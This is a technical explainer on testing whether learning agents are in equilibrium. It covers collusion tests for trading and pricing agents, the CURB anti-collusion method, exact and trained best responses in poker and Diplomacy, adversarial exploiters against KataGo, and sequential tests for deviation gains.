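The researchers then looked for a profitable deviation. They averaged the learned trades into one fixed schedule and trained ten new agents to sell against it. All ten reduced their mean costs, and the researchers averaged their trades into a deviation schedule. Because the fixed schedule could not respond to the new agents' trades, this established only that two traders who follow it without reacting to each other are not in equilibrium.

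The test of the original agents forced one of them to make the first trade of the deviation schedule and then let it return to its learned policy. The test compared that agent's cost over the whole round in three branches.

| Branch | Deviating agent's first trade | Other agent | Deviating agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deviation | Learned | Follows its learned policy | C_B |
| Deviation without a response | Forced | Sells as if nothing had happened | C_0 |
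| Deviation with the learned response | Forced | Reacts according to its learned policy | C_R |

The temptation is G = C_B − C_0, the saving if the other agent doesn't react. The punishment is H = C_R − C_0, the extra cost that the reaction imposes. The one-period gain is G − H, or C_B − C_R, and the incentive condition for a repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes G ≤ H.

With only the first and third branches, a tester would know that the deviation lost money but not why. It might have been a bad trade whether or not the opponent responded. A positive G in the middle branch rules this out, because it means the same trade would have been profitable against an unresponsive opponent.

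Koulouris and Campajola ran 500 test rounds for each of the ten pairs, with each agent in turn as the deviator, giving 10,000 comparisons. G was positive and smaller than H in every comparison. The other agent reacted by selling more in periods 2 to 5, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell.

The 10,000 comparisons provide about as much independent evidence as 20 tests, two for each pair. The researchers set random price movements almost to zero and switched off randomness in the agents' choices, so the 500 rounds for each pair were nearly identical. The agent passed all 20 tests, so the result is still consistent for this particular deviation.

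The forced deviation was also the easiest to punish, because it came in the first period and left the other agent nine periods to react. A deviation in period 9 can't be punished, because in period 10 each agent must sell whatever it has left. Suppose both agents have 20 units left before period 9 and one plans to sell 10 in each of the last two periods. The other does better by selling about 11.7 and then 8.3 than by selling 10 each time. Selling equal amounts in every period therefore cannot be an equilibrium, however harshly the agents punish early deviations. Koulouris and Campajola didn't force any later trades, so their results don't show whether their agents left such gains available.

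Koulouris and Campajola also found that reacting to the deviation cost the punishing agent about as much as keeping to its original path, but some nearby selling schedules would have reduced its cost while hurting the deviator less. They take this as a sign of how strongly the agent punishes. It also means the agent isn't playing a best response after a deviation, so the pair is not in subgame-perfect equilibrium. The threat of punishment might be less credible to an opponent that accounts for this, although a frozen policy will carry it out regardless.

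As further evidence, the researchers searched the training records for first trades that matched the tested deviation. These trades became more common until about round 18,000 and then rarer, and the researchers interpreted this pattern as successful deterrence. But they also gradually reduced the agents' random exploration until round 30,000, which should by itself make unusual trades rarer.

The most informative missing test is to train a new agent against a frozen policy that can still react. The researchers had already used the training method against the fixed schedule. Using it against the frozen policy would give a lower bound on the full-policy gain.

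### Using the incentive condition to prevent collusion

If only punishment makes deviations unprofitable, removing it should make high prices unstable, because by the incentive condition any positive gain from deviating is then enough to break the arrangement. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, use this reasoning to design a training method called CURB.

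An agent that punishes must behave differently after its rival defects than after its rival cooperates. CURB measures this difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 if the agent chooses each price with the same probability in both cases, and 1 if the two cases have no prices in common. For example, if there are two prices and the agent charges the high one 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 20 per cent after a defection, the distance is 0.7.

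During training, CURB subtracts λ times this distance from the agent's reward, where λ is the strength of the penalty. CURB counts a rival's price as a defection if it is below the median of recent prices. An agent that ignores its rival's past prices receives no penalty.

Sivachandran and Paleja point out that both agents could avoid the penalty by always charging the monopoly price. This isn't an equilibrium, because either could undercut the other without being punished, but learning agents may fail to discover that. CURB therefore gives each agent five invented experiences every 100 periods. In each one, the agent undercuts its rival, the rival doesn't retaliate, and the agent earns the profit that the demand formula predicts. These examples teach the agent the stage-game gain from undercutting, and the penalty makes the agent more likely to keep that gain.

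In the Q-learning duopoly, over 20 runs per condition, the combination almost eliminated collusion.

| Training method | Average profit (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.882 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 0.003 |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 0.002 |

CURB needed both the penalty and the invented experiences. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone reduced profits only partly, and the invented experiences alone left them near their original level. With a weaker penalty, CURB had little effect (λ = 0.05) or a partial effect (λ = 0.1). At λ = 0.5, profits fell to about the competitive level in markets with three firms and in markets where firms choose quantities instead of prices. CURB also substantially reduced collusion between agents that used neural networks to estimate the value of each price.

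Sivachandran and Paleja then forced one agent to cut its price, as in the earlier studies. After training without an intervention, the other agent also cut its price, and both prices then recovered. After training with the penalty alone at λ = 0.5, the other agent did not react, which is direct evidence that the penalty removes the response to a deviation. They did not report the same test for full CURB or calculate any agent's best response, although the exact method for 225 states would work on their Q-learning agents.

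They also prove that, with a large enough λ, no equilibrium sustained by punishment can survive training. The proof doesn't explain the experimental results, because the values of λ they tested were too small for it to apply. The required λ is at least the difference between the highest and lowest possible profits in a period. In units of monopoly profit, which the experiments use, that difference is about 1, twice the largest λ they tried. Mild punishments require a far higher λ. If a deviation from a price of 1.78 leads to a single period in which both firms charge 1.47, the formula gives a required λ of about 65.

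The proof also covers only policies that form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that colluding Q-learning agents reach one, but Calvano and colleagues found that such agents very rarely do. CURB seems to work because it discourages all reactions, whether or not they belong to an equilibrium.

That breadth is also a drawback. A firm that lowers its price because a rival has become cheaper may only be competing, as Tran and Yu's 29 to 44 per cent figure illustrates, but CURB penalises this reaction along with retaliation. The penalty does no harm at a stable competitive price, but where costs and demand change, it could discourage firms from responding to cheaper rivals. The invented experiences also require a demand formula, which a real firm would have to estimate. Firms would have little reason to adopt the method voluntarily, since it lowered their profits by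 about 31 per cent in these experiments.

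## Poker and other zero-sum games: exact and trained best responses

Research on two-player games such as poker and Go has a standard test that Koulouris and Campajola did not use, which is to train a new agent against a frozen policy that can still react. These games are zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. The deviation gain therefore has a stronger meaning than in a pricing market, because it limits how much any opponent can win, even one that keeps learning.

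### What the gain guarantees

NashConv is the sum of both players' deviation gains. In a two-player zero-sum game, their current payoffs add up to zero, so NashConv equals the sum of their best-response payoffs.

Let v be player 1's value, which makes player 2's value −v. If player 1's strategy has exploitability e₁, in the older sense that describes a single strategy, a worst-case opponent holds player 1 to v − e₁ and earns e₁ − v. If player 2's strategy has exploitability e₂, player 1's best response earns v + e₂. Adding the two best-response payoffs gives

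NashConv = (v + e₂) + (e₁ − v) = e₁ + e₂.

If NashConv is 0.02 in a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent, even one that knows a player's strategy, can push that player's average payoff more than 0.02 below its equilibrium payoff. The players' current payoffs must also be within 0.02 of their equilibrium payoffs. In the earlier game with options A and B, one agent was 10 points short of equilibrium even though the largest gain was only 0.01, which cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. The guarantee doesn't extend to three or more players, because two opponents could change their strategies together.

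In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose both players choose rock with probability 0.5, and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

| Action | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Both players average 0 because they use the same strategy. Either could earn 0.25 by always playing paper, so each has a gain of 0.25 and NashConv is 0.5. If both switched to paper, they would tie every round.

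A player's gain here comes from a weakness in its opponent's strategy. If player 1 moved to the equilibrium strategy of one third each, it could still gain 0.25 by playing paper against player 2's excess of rock. Player 2's gain would fall to 0, because player 1's strategy would no longer have a weakness to exploit. The opponent's gain therefore shows how safe a player's own strategy is.

### Exact best responses with hidden cards

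In poker, a best response can depend only on what the player has seen, so it must choose the same action in all situations that look the same to the player. Game theorists group these situations into an information set, also called an information state. For example, all deals in which a player holds the same cards and has seen the same bets belong to one information set, whatever the opponent holds.

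A tester can compute it by walking through the game tree, which contains every possible deal and sequence of actions.

1. Give each position a weight by multiplying the probabilities of the deals and of the frozen opponent's actions that lead to it. Leave out the deviating player's own actions, since those are what the calculation has to choose.
2. At the end of each line of play, multiply the payoff by the weight.
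3. Work backwards. Where chance or the opponent acts, add up the values of the branches. Where the deviating player acts, add up the values of each action over the whole information set and keep the action with the highest total.
4. The total at the start of the game is the best-response payoff. Subtract the current payoff to get the gain.

Kuhn poker, played with a jack, a queen and a king, shows why step 3 matters. Each player puts in one chip, and a bet costs one more. Suppose the frozen opponent always bets with the king, bets half the time with the jack and never bets with the queen. The deviating player holds the queen and faces a bet. The opponent bets twice as often with the king as with the jack, so it holds the king with probability two thirds. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling loses 2 chips against the king and wins 2 against the jack, an average loss of 0.67 chips, so the best response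 is to call.

Calculating the best action separately for each hidden card would give a fold against the king and a call against the jack, for an average of 0. This would overstate the gain, because a player who can't see the opponent's card couldn't follow that plan.

### A re-evaluation with exact best responses

Until recently, most public code for this calculation covered only small games, so researchers often compared algorithms by playing them against each other. Such comparisons can mislead because a win over one opponent is little evidence of how an algorithm will do against another. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors but loses to paper. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) implemented exact calculations for five much larger games and used them to test a widespread belief about training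 methods.

Policy-gradient methods, including the PPO used to train the trading agents, shift a policy directly towards actions that have earned more. When two such learners play each other in a game with hidden information, each tends to adapt to the other's latest strategy, so their strategies cycle. Many researchers therefore assumed that these methods would fail and built specialised algorithms on procedures from game theory. One is fictitious play, in which each player learns a best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies. Another is double oracle, which repeatedly adds a best response to a growing collection of strategies. A third is counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces regret separately in every information state.

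The five games were a version of liar's dice and four board games in which players can't see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn.

| Game | Positions | Information states | First player's equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark hex, 3 × 3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
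| Abrupt dark hex, 3 × 3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Dark hex has about 3,000 positions for every information state, so storing the whole game tree would take far more memory than storing only the players' decisions. Rudolph and colleagues used the sequence form, which describes a policy by the probability a player gives to each sequence of its own actions. They also generated the payoffs during the calculation instead of storing them. In the board games, they divided the work among several processor threads after the first two moves. Each calculation took roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

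They report half of NashConv, which is what a worst-case opponent would earn on average if it played first in half of the games. Averaging over who plays first removes the first player's advantage, which is large in most of these games. A policy that scores zero would, on average, at least tie with any opponent.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. Three were policy-gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). The others were NFSP, based on fictitious play; PSRO, based on double oracle and introduced in the paper that defined NashConv; ESCHER, based on regret minimisation; and R-NaD, a non-standard policy-gradient method. They first tried 50 settings per algorithm in each game, with three runs each, then ran the five best settings ten more times with new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs.

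None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the ordinary policy-gradient methods. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO was uncompetitive in most, although it found exact equilibria of dark hex in some runs. NFSP and R-NaD came close in a few cases. Direct matches gave a similar ranking. In liar's dice, for example, PPO won an average of 0.49 per game against PSRO and 0.09 against NFSP.

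Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies tuned policy-gradient methods badly, partly because researchers expected the methods to fail. The bonus for unpredictable play was probably too small. Settings borrowed from single-agent problems can be unsuitable for hidden-information games because agents in these games often need to randomise, which an agent learning alone usually doesn't.

The results show that ordinary policy-gradient methods can compete in such games, contrary to earlier belief, but not that they are best in general. Four of the five games are similar, and the study included only one algorithm from each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist. Training stopped after 10 million steps, when all the algorithms were probably still improving. The researchers also tuned the specialised algorithms themselves while expecting them to do worse, though they published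 every run and all the code so that others can try better settings.

Exact scoring is also useful when a computer designs the algorithms. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses because an agent can score well against fixed opponents by exploiting their particular mistakes, yet still be easy to exploit itself.

### Training an exploiter

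The exact calculation must cover every position the frozen opponent can reach, which is impossible in the largest games. Researchers completed it in 2011 for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰, which would take about 10¹⁴² seconds to check at a billion billion a second, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰.

Poker researchers first used a shortcut called local best response, which searches a few moves ahead and estimates the rest with a simple rule. Its results depend heavily on the tester's settings. Against one fixed no-limit policy, the estimate ranged from 496 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, depending on which bet sizes the search could use.

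In *Approximate exploitability*, first posted in 2020, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the simple rule with a neural network that learns from play against the frozen policy. When it is the exploiter's turn, their method works as follows:

1. Use the opponent's frozen policy and its actions so far to calculate the probability of each hidden hand, as in the Kuhn poker example, and draw a hand from these probabilities.
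2. Play forward from there. The exploiter tries actions that look promising, and the opponent follows its frozen policy. If the simulation reaches a new position before the game ends, the network estimates the payoff.
3. Repeat this many times and combine the results for each information state, so that the exploiter can't fit its action to a card it wouldn't see.
4. Favour the action that the search chose most often.

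After each game, the network learns to predict the result and the search's choices, which improves later searches. Timbers and colleagues checked the method on simple policies whose exact exploitability they knew. The table shows NashConv in limit hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Frozen policy | Exact | Trained exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
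| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
| Acts at random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

Against the random player, the trained exploiter found 90 per cent of the available gain and local best response found 65 per cent. In smaller games, including Leduc poker and Connect 4, the trained exploiter found at least 95 per cent. Its lowest score was 77 per cent, against a player that always raised in a simplified no-limit game. For that game, the researchers had only an upper bound on the exact gain, so the true percentage may be higher.

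These opponents behave the same way whatever happens in the game, so they are easy to exploit. Finding 90 per cent of the gain against a random player doesn't mean the method would find 90 per cent against a strong one.

In the harder test, the exploiter played Go against a replica of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself. It won 90 per cent of games when the replica chose moves without searching ahead, and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 search steps per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that the version with search played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

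An exploiter's win rate can be converted into a deviation gain. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a frozen program averages 0 against a copy of itself when they alternate colours. An exploiter that also alternates colours and wins a share w of its games averages 2w − 1. A win rate of 65 per cent therefore shows that the best-response gain, averaged over the two players, is at least 0.3.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

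Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They had their exploiter play against a frozen KataGo and trained it only on the exploiter's moves, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. They could query KataGo's network for its likely moves but couldn't see its weights. An untrained exploiter would learn little from losing every game, so they started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the exploiter improved.

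Their first exploiter got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second exploiter against the corrected program, using about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's own training. The exploiter gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often detects the threat only one move before the capture. The exploiter won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the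 strongest human level. This implies a gain of at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. The exploiter still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

This exploiter beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it loses to human amateurs, so no single ranking by strength can describe all the results. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the exploiter's strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

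A profitable deviation is not surprising in itself. Go has no hidden information, and under rules that exclude draws, one colour can force a win with perfect play. A perfect opponent playing that colour beats any program. When a program that never acts at random plays the winning colour, it either beats every possible sequence of replies or loses to at least one, which a best response would use every time. Averaged over both colours, the exact gain for such a program can only be 0 or 1, and any realistic program would score 1.

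The exact gain therefore can't distinguish a good Go program from a bad one. The programs differ in how much computing it takes to find a winning strategy against them, so Wang and colleagues report the compute used to train the exploiter along with its win rate. They also require the exploiter to win through a specific weakness, because an attacker could otherwise succeed just by training a better ordinary Go player.

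### Defences and failed exploiters

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions based on the ring attack. The new versions soon beat the original exploiter. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own against newly trained exploiters. For the first of their own defences, they alternated between training an exploiter and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to see whether the old design had caused the weakness.

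| Defence | Search steps per move | Exploiter's win rate | Implied payoff (2w − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | +0.82 |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | +0.12 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | +0.62 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | −0.16 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | +0.56 |

The 91 per cent came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The other four rows show variants of the ring attack. Humans find the variants similar and about equally easy to counter, but a program that had learned to stop one often failed against the next. The exploiter with 81 per cent used less than 5 per cent of the defended program's training compute.

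The exploiter in the fourth row wins 42 per cent of games, which doesn't prove a profitable deviation, because a copy of the program would win half. The result still exposes a serious weakness, since a player with such a crude strategy shouldn't beat a superhuman program at all. It also shows why a tester must fix the amount of search before measuring a gain, because the same network with more search is a different policy.

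A trained exploiter's gain is only a lower bound on what a best response could gain, so an exploiter's failure doesn't show that a program is safe. Either the program has little to exploit or the exploiter learned badly, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone.

In the nine-round experiment, the exploiters from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively poorly against the programs they had trained to beat, which made those programs look safer than they were. The round-9 exploiter, which trained for longer, could beat all of those programs, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier exploiters had got stuck on poor strategies. Another exploiter won 81 per cent against the final program at 512 search steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. The round-9 exploiter won 42 per cent even when the program used 16 times as much search, so a tester who had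 trained only the other exploiter might have wrongly concluded that a little more search makes the program safe.

The same problem affects comparisons between agents. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of the card game Legends of Code and Magic, finds that agents closely matched in direct play are 28 points apart when each faces a learner trained to exploit it. This is further evidence that strength in ordinary play doesn't imply robustness. However, the study trained only one exploiter per defence, so part of the difference could be because one exploiter learned better than another.

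In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) used trained exploiters to compare algorithms in five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game. Policies from NFSP and PSRO were easy to exploit, and this result is firm because the exploiters found actual winning strategies. The researchers also found their own policies robust, but this result is less certain because they tested them with only one type of exploiter, a neural-network version of Q-learning.

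Testers can make a failed attack more informative by training several exploiters with different methods and starting points, and by reporting how much compute each used. They can also check that the same exploiters succeed against policies with known weaknesses, as Timbers and colleagues did. Even then, the result applies only to the attacks they tried. An upper limit on the gain requires an exact calculation or a proof.

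Tseng and colleagues found that a program needs little compute to learn to resist any fixed attack. In the nine-round experiment, training the exploiters took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. They therefore suggest looking for faster ways to produce varied attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them.

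## Large populations and language-model agents: searching for a deviation by trial

Each agent has its own deviation gain, so a simulated social network of 1,000 agents has 1,000 to measure. A language model has no price table from which a tester could calculate a best response. In either case, testers can search by trial. They hold the other agents' strategies fixed, try some alternatives for one agent, and report the gain from the best one. The reported gain can be too low if the search missed a better alternative, or too high because the best of many noisy results is partly luck.

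### Retraining one agent among many

In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) simulated how opinions spread through networks of up to 1,000 agents. In each episode the truth is either 0 or 1, and some or all of the agents receive a noisy private hint about it. In each of 20 rounds, every agent sees its neighbours' last guesses and then guesses 0, guesses 1 or stays silent. The reward is 0.1 for a correct guess, −0.2 for a wrong one and 0 for silence. Agents also receive a reward on the same scale for agreeing with their neighbours. The researchers varied how much weight agents gave to truth and to conformity.

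To test for a Nash equilibrium, Seier and colleagues froze a trained population, picked one agent at random, gave it a new, untrained network and trained it against the others. They did this separately for three agents. The three agents' own rewards rose by up to 20 per cent on average, with the largest increases in populations that gave most weight to the truth. They conclude that the populations had not fully converged to an equilibrium.

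Because wrong guesses are penalised so heavily, a modest improvement in accuracy can produce a gain of this size. An agent that cares only about the truth and always guesses receives an average reward of 0.3p − 0.2 per round, where p is the share of its guesses that are correct. Raising p from 90 to 94.7 per cent increases the reward from 0.07 to 0.084, or by 20 per cent. Part of the gain may also come from the retrained agent having its own network. In the original training, all agents shared one network, which received each agent's identification number as an input.

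One agent's gain is enough to rule out an equilibrium, but testing three agents gives little information about the largest gain in the population. If 5 per cent of agents could gain far more than the rest, three randomly chosen agents would include none of them 86 per cent of the time, and a tester would need about 59 agents for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The researchers note that retraining every agent would take a lot of computation. Choosing agents by their position in the network, such as some with many neighbours and some with few, would improve the test with less computation.

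Seier and colleagues argue that the result doesn't invalidate their model, because people may not play equilibrium strategies either. That is a reasonable defence of a model of human behaviour. Their main finding is that agents in large networks often guess against their own beliefs to fit in. The 20 per cent figure casts less doubt on that finding than it might seem to, because the behaviour occurred in conforming populations, and the largest gains from retraining were in truth-seeking ones.

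### One exploiter against six copies

A tester doesn't have to choose among agents if they all use the same policy. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues tested policies for Diplomacy this way in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write down their moves and reveal them at the same time, and the "no-press" version forbids them to talk. A single turn allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ combinations of moves, so an exact best response is infeasible to compute.

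The researchers put one exploiter into a game with six copies of the frozen policy. On each turn, the exploiter chose its moves as follows:

1. Draw a small set of candidate moves from an existing policy.
2. Draw several sets of moves for the six opponents from the frozen policy.
3. Combine every candidate with every set of opponents' moves, and use a neural network to estimate the exploiter's final score from each resulting position.
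4. Play the candidate with the highest average estimate.

This exploiter looks only one turn ahead and does no training of its own, so a better one may exist. A win scores 1. If the game reaches its time limit, the surviving players share the point equally. Seven identical agents therefore average 1/7, or 14.3 per cent. The strongest exploiters reached 48 per cent, which implies a deviation gain of at least 0.34.

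This weakness did not show up in ordinary matches. When Anthony and colleagues put one copy of another program into games with six agents trained by their best method, no program averaged more than 13.5 per cent.

They also tested an exploiter that had less information about its opponents. It drew its candidates from a policy that imitated human players, took its score estimates from a separate training run, and used only a few samples of the opponents' moves. The gain from this limited exploiter fell as training went on, while the gain from the strongest exploiter hardly changed. Training had made the agents harder to exploit with limited information about their play, but not with full access to their policy.

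### A short training run and a list of scripts

When an agent has several objectives, a tester must choose how to weight them before measuring any gain. A traffic-signal controller, for example, may have two objectives, letting many vehicles through and keeping its queues equal. Suppose a deviation raises the first objective by 4 and lowers the second by 1. With weights of 0.5 each, the controller gains 1.5, but with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 it loses 0.5. Whether the same strategies are stable can therefore depend on the weights.

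Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, define a stricter kind of instability that doesn't depend on the weights. Under their definition, a deviation counts only if it improves every objective, so the deviation in the example would not count. In their larger experiments, they measured weighted gains instead. They trained pairs of agents in four games, ten times per method, and tested each pair on 60 randomly drawn weight profiles.

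For each agent and each profile, they froze the other agent and trained a new learner for 600 episodes. They also tried two or three game-specific scripted strategies, such as always demanding little in a negotiation. The agent's gain was the highest payoff among the new learner and the scripted strategies, minus the agent's current payoff. The "Nash gap" was the larger of the two agents' gains, or zero if both were negative.

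Their own training method begins with 2,000 episodes in which the agents ignore rewards and seek out actions they have rarely tried. They compared it with four other methods.

| Game | Average payoff, own method | Average gap, own method | Largest gap over 60 profiles, own method | Average gap, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 19.2 | 10.5 | 43.4 | 25.5–26.3 |
| Traffic signals | 15.0 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 13.7–14.2 |
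| Resource race | 19.0 | 3.1 | 14.0 | 15.5–18.9 |
| Negotiation | 77.9 | 5.8 | 16.2 | 18.5–20.6 |

The method had the smallest gap in all four games, but its agents were still some way from equilibrium. In the predator game, the average gap was more than half of the average payoff.

The negotiation game shows why the scripts matter. Two agents demand a low, medium or high share in each of 30 rounds. With equal weights on the two objectives, each earns 2 a round if both always demand medium, for a total of 60. An agent that switches to high earns 2.25 a round, for a total of 67.5. An agent that switches to low earns only 1.25 a round until it has made 12 low demands in a row. It then has a reputation for cooperation, which raises its payoff to 3.25 a round for the remaining 18 rounds, so its total is 15 + 58.5 = 73.5.

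The true gain is therefore 13.5, but a search that never finds the reputation would give 7.5. An agent that chooses at random makes 12 low demands in its first 12 rounds about once in 531,000 episodes. The script finds this deviation immediately because its author knew the rules. A tester can't write such a script for a game whose best strategies nobody knows.

The comparison between methods may also favour the researchers' own. Their 600-episode learner is a short version of the method under test, so it will probably miss any deviation that the method missed in 8,000 episodes. The scripts reduce this problem but cover only a few simple strategies.

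### Search error and selection error

Suppose a tester tries several deviations and reports the one with the highest measured gain. The difference between the reported gain and the true full-policy gain then has two parts:

reported gain − full-policy gain = (true gain of the chosen deviation − full-policy gain) + measurement error of the chosen deviation.

The part in brackets is the search error. It can't be positive, which is why a trained exploiter gives a lower bound. The measurement error averages zero for a deviation picked in advance. For the winner of a comparison, it is positive on average, which is called the selection error, because a deviation is more likely to win if luck raised its score.

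For example, suppose a tester tries 20 deviations that all have a true gain of zero. Each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 measured gains will be about 0.19 on average.

| Deviations tried | Expected highest result when every true gain is zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

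A wider search reduces the search error but increases the selection error, and the two can cancel. For example, if the true gain were 0.19 and the search found nothing useful, the tester might still report 0.19.

The tester can remove the selection error by using the first results only to choose a deviation, then measuring that deviation again in new episodes. Luck in the first episodes doesn't affect the new ones, so the new measurement is correct on average for that deviation. In the example, its expected value is zero. The reported gain is again a lower bound, apart from random error, which the tester can state as a confidence interval.

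The second test adds little work because only one deviation needs it. Suppose the tester first measured 20 deviations for 50 episodes each, or 1,000 episodes in total. Running another 1,000 on the winner alone would reduce the standard deviation of its error from 0.1 to about 0.022. But if the result is disappointing and the tester tries the runner-up, then the next, until one looks profitable, the tester is selecting again. Choosing the best of several saved versions of an exploiter is also selection, so the chosen version needs a second test too.

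Setting negative results to zero raises the average even when testers try only one deviation. If the true gain were zero and the standard deviation were the same 0.1, measurements adjusted this way would average 0.04. Testers should therefore average the results before setting any negative value to zero.

Lin and colleagues measured each scripted strategy over 10 episodes and each trained learner over 50, and they don't describe re-testing the winner on new episodes. They call their gap a lower bound because the search may miss better deviations. The chosen deviation's real gain is a lower bound, but a noisy measurement of that gain can be too high. This shouldn't affect the resource race or the negotiation, where nothing is random once both agents follow fixed rules. In the other two games, prey move and vehicles arrive at random, but choosing among at most four candidates adds a bias of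 only about one standard deviation of the measurement error. That probably doesn't explain the large differences between methods. The largest gap over 60 profiles is more likely to be overestimated, because it is itself the highest of 60 noisy results.

The Diplomacy exploiter chose every move from noisy estimates, but its 48 per cent came from the results of the games it then played, so luck in those estimates didn't inflate the score. The score still reflects some selection, because the researchers reported the strongest of several exploiters. The 20 per cent in the opinion study does too, because it is the highest of several averages, one for each balance between truth and conformity.

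### A test that runs while the agents play

Fresh runs require a simulator that the tester can restart. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) developed a test for agents that are already playing. The agents repeatedly play the same one-round game, with payoffs between 0 and 1. After every round, the tester compares what each agent earned with what each alternative action would have earned against the others' actual moves.

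The test works like a series of bets that the agents are not in equilibrium. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 on every alternative action and updates it after each round:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (payoff of the alternative − actual payoff)],

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. In a Nash equilibrium no alternative earns more on average, so no stake should be expected to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that a stake ever reaches a value b to at most 1/b.

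With three agents and ten actions each, there are 30 stakes. If the tester raises an alarm when any stake reaches 30/0.05 = 600, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the test runs. The factor of 30 corrects for selecting the best-looking alternative. The tester can also check the stakes after every round, whereas repeating an ordinary statistical test as the data grow would make a false alarm increasingly likely.

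The length of the test depends on the size of the gain. In the earlier game of matching pennies, the first player showed heads 60 per cent of the time, and the second could gain 0.2 by always showing tails, which is 0.1 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The game has four stakes, so the threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is 80. With the best bet size, the stake on "always tails" grows by about 1 per cent a round.

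| First player's share of heads | Second player's gain (0–1 scale) | Approximate rounds until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 440 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 44,000 |
| 50.1% | 0.001 | 4.4 million |

A gain one tenth as large takes about 100 times as long to detect. Since a gain can be arbitrarily close to zero, no number of rounds is enough to detect every departure from equilibrium. Gauthier and colleagues therefore test equilibrium against the alternative that some agent could gain at least η, a positive minimum that the tester chooses. Their guarantee about detection time covers only gains of at least η.

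The best bet size also depends on the unknown gain. In another version of the test, the tester averages the stakes over all bet sizes and so doesn't need to know η. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, and the expected time until the alarm is at most

12 × [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2)]/η².

For the player who shows heads 60 per cent of the time, this limit is about 10,200 rounds, much longer than the 440 in the table. If there is no alarm by then, a tester can conclude only that a gain large enough to have triggered one is unlikely.

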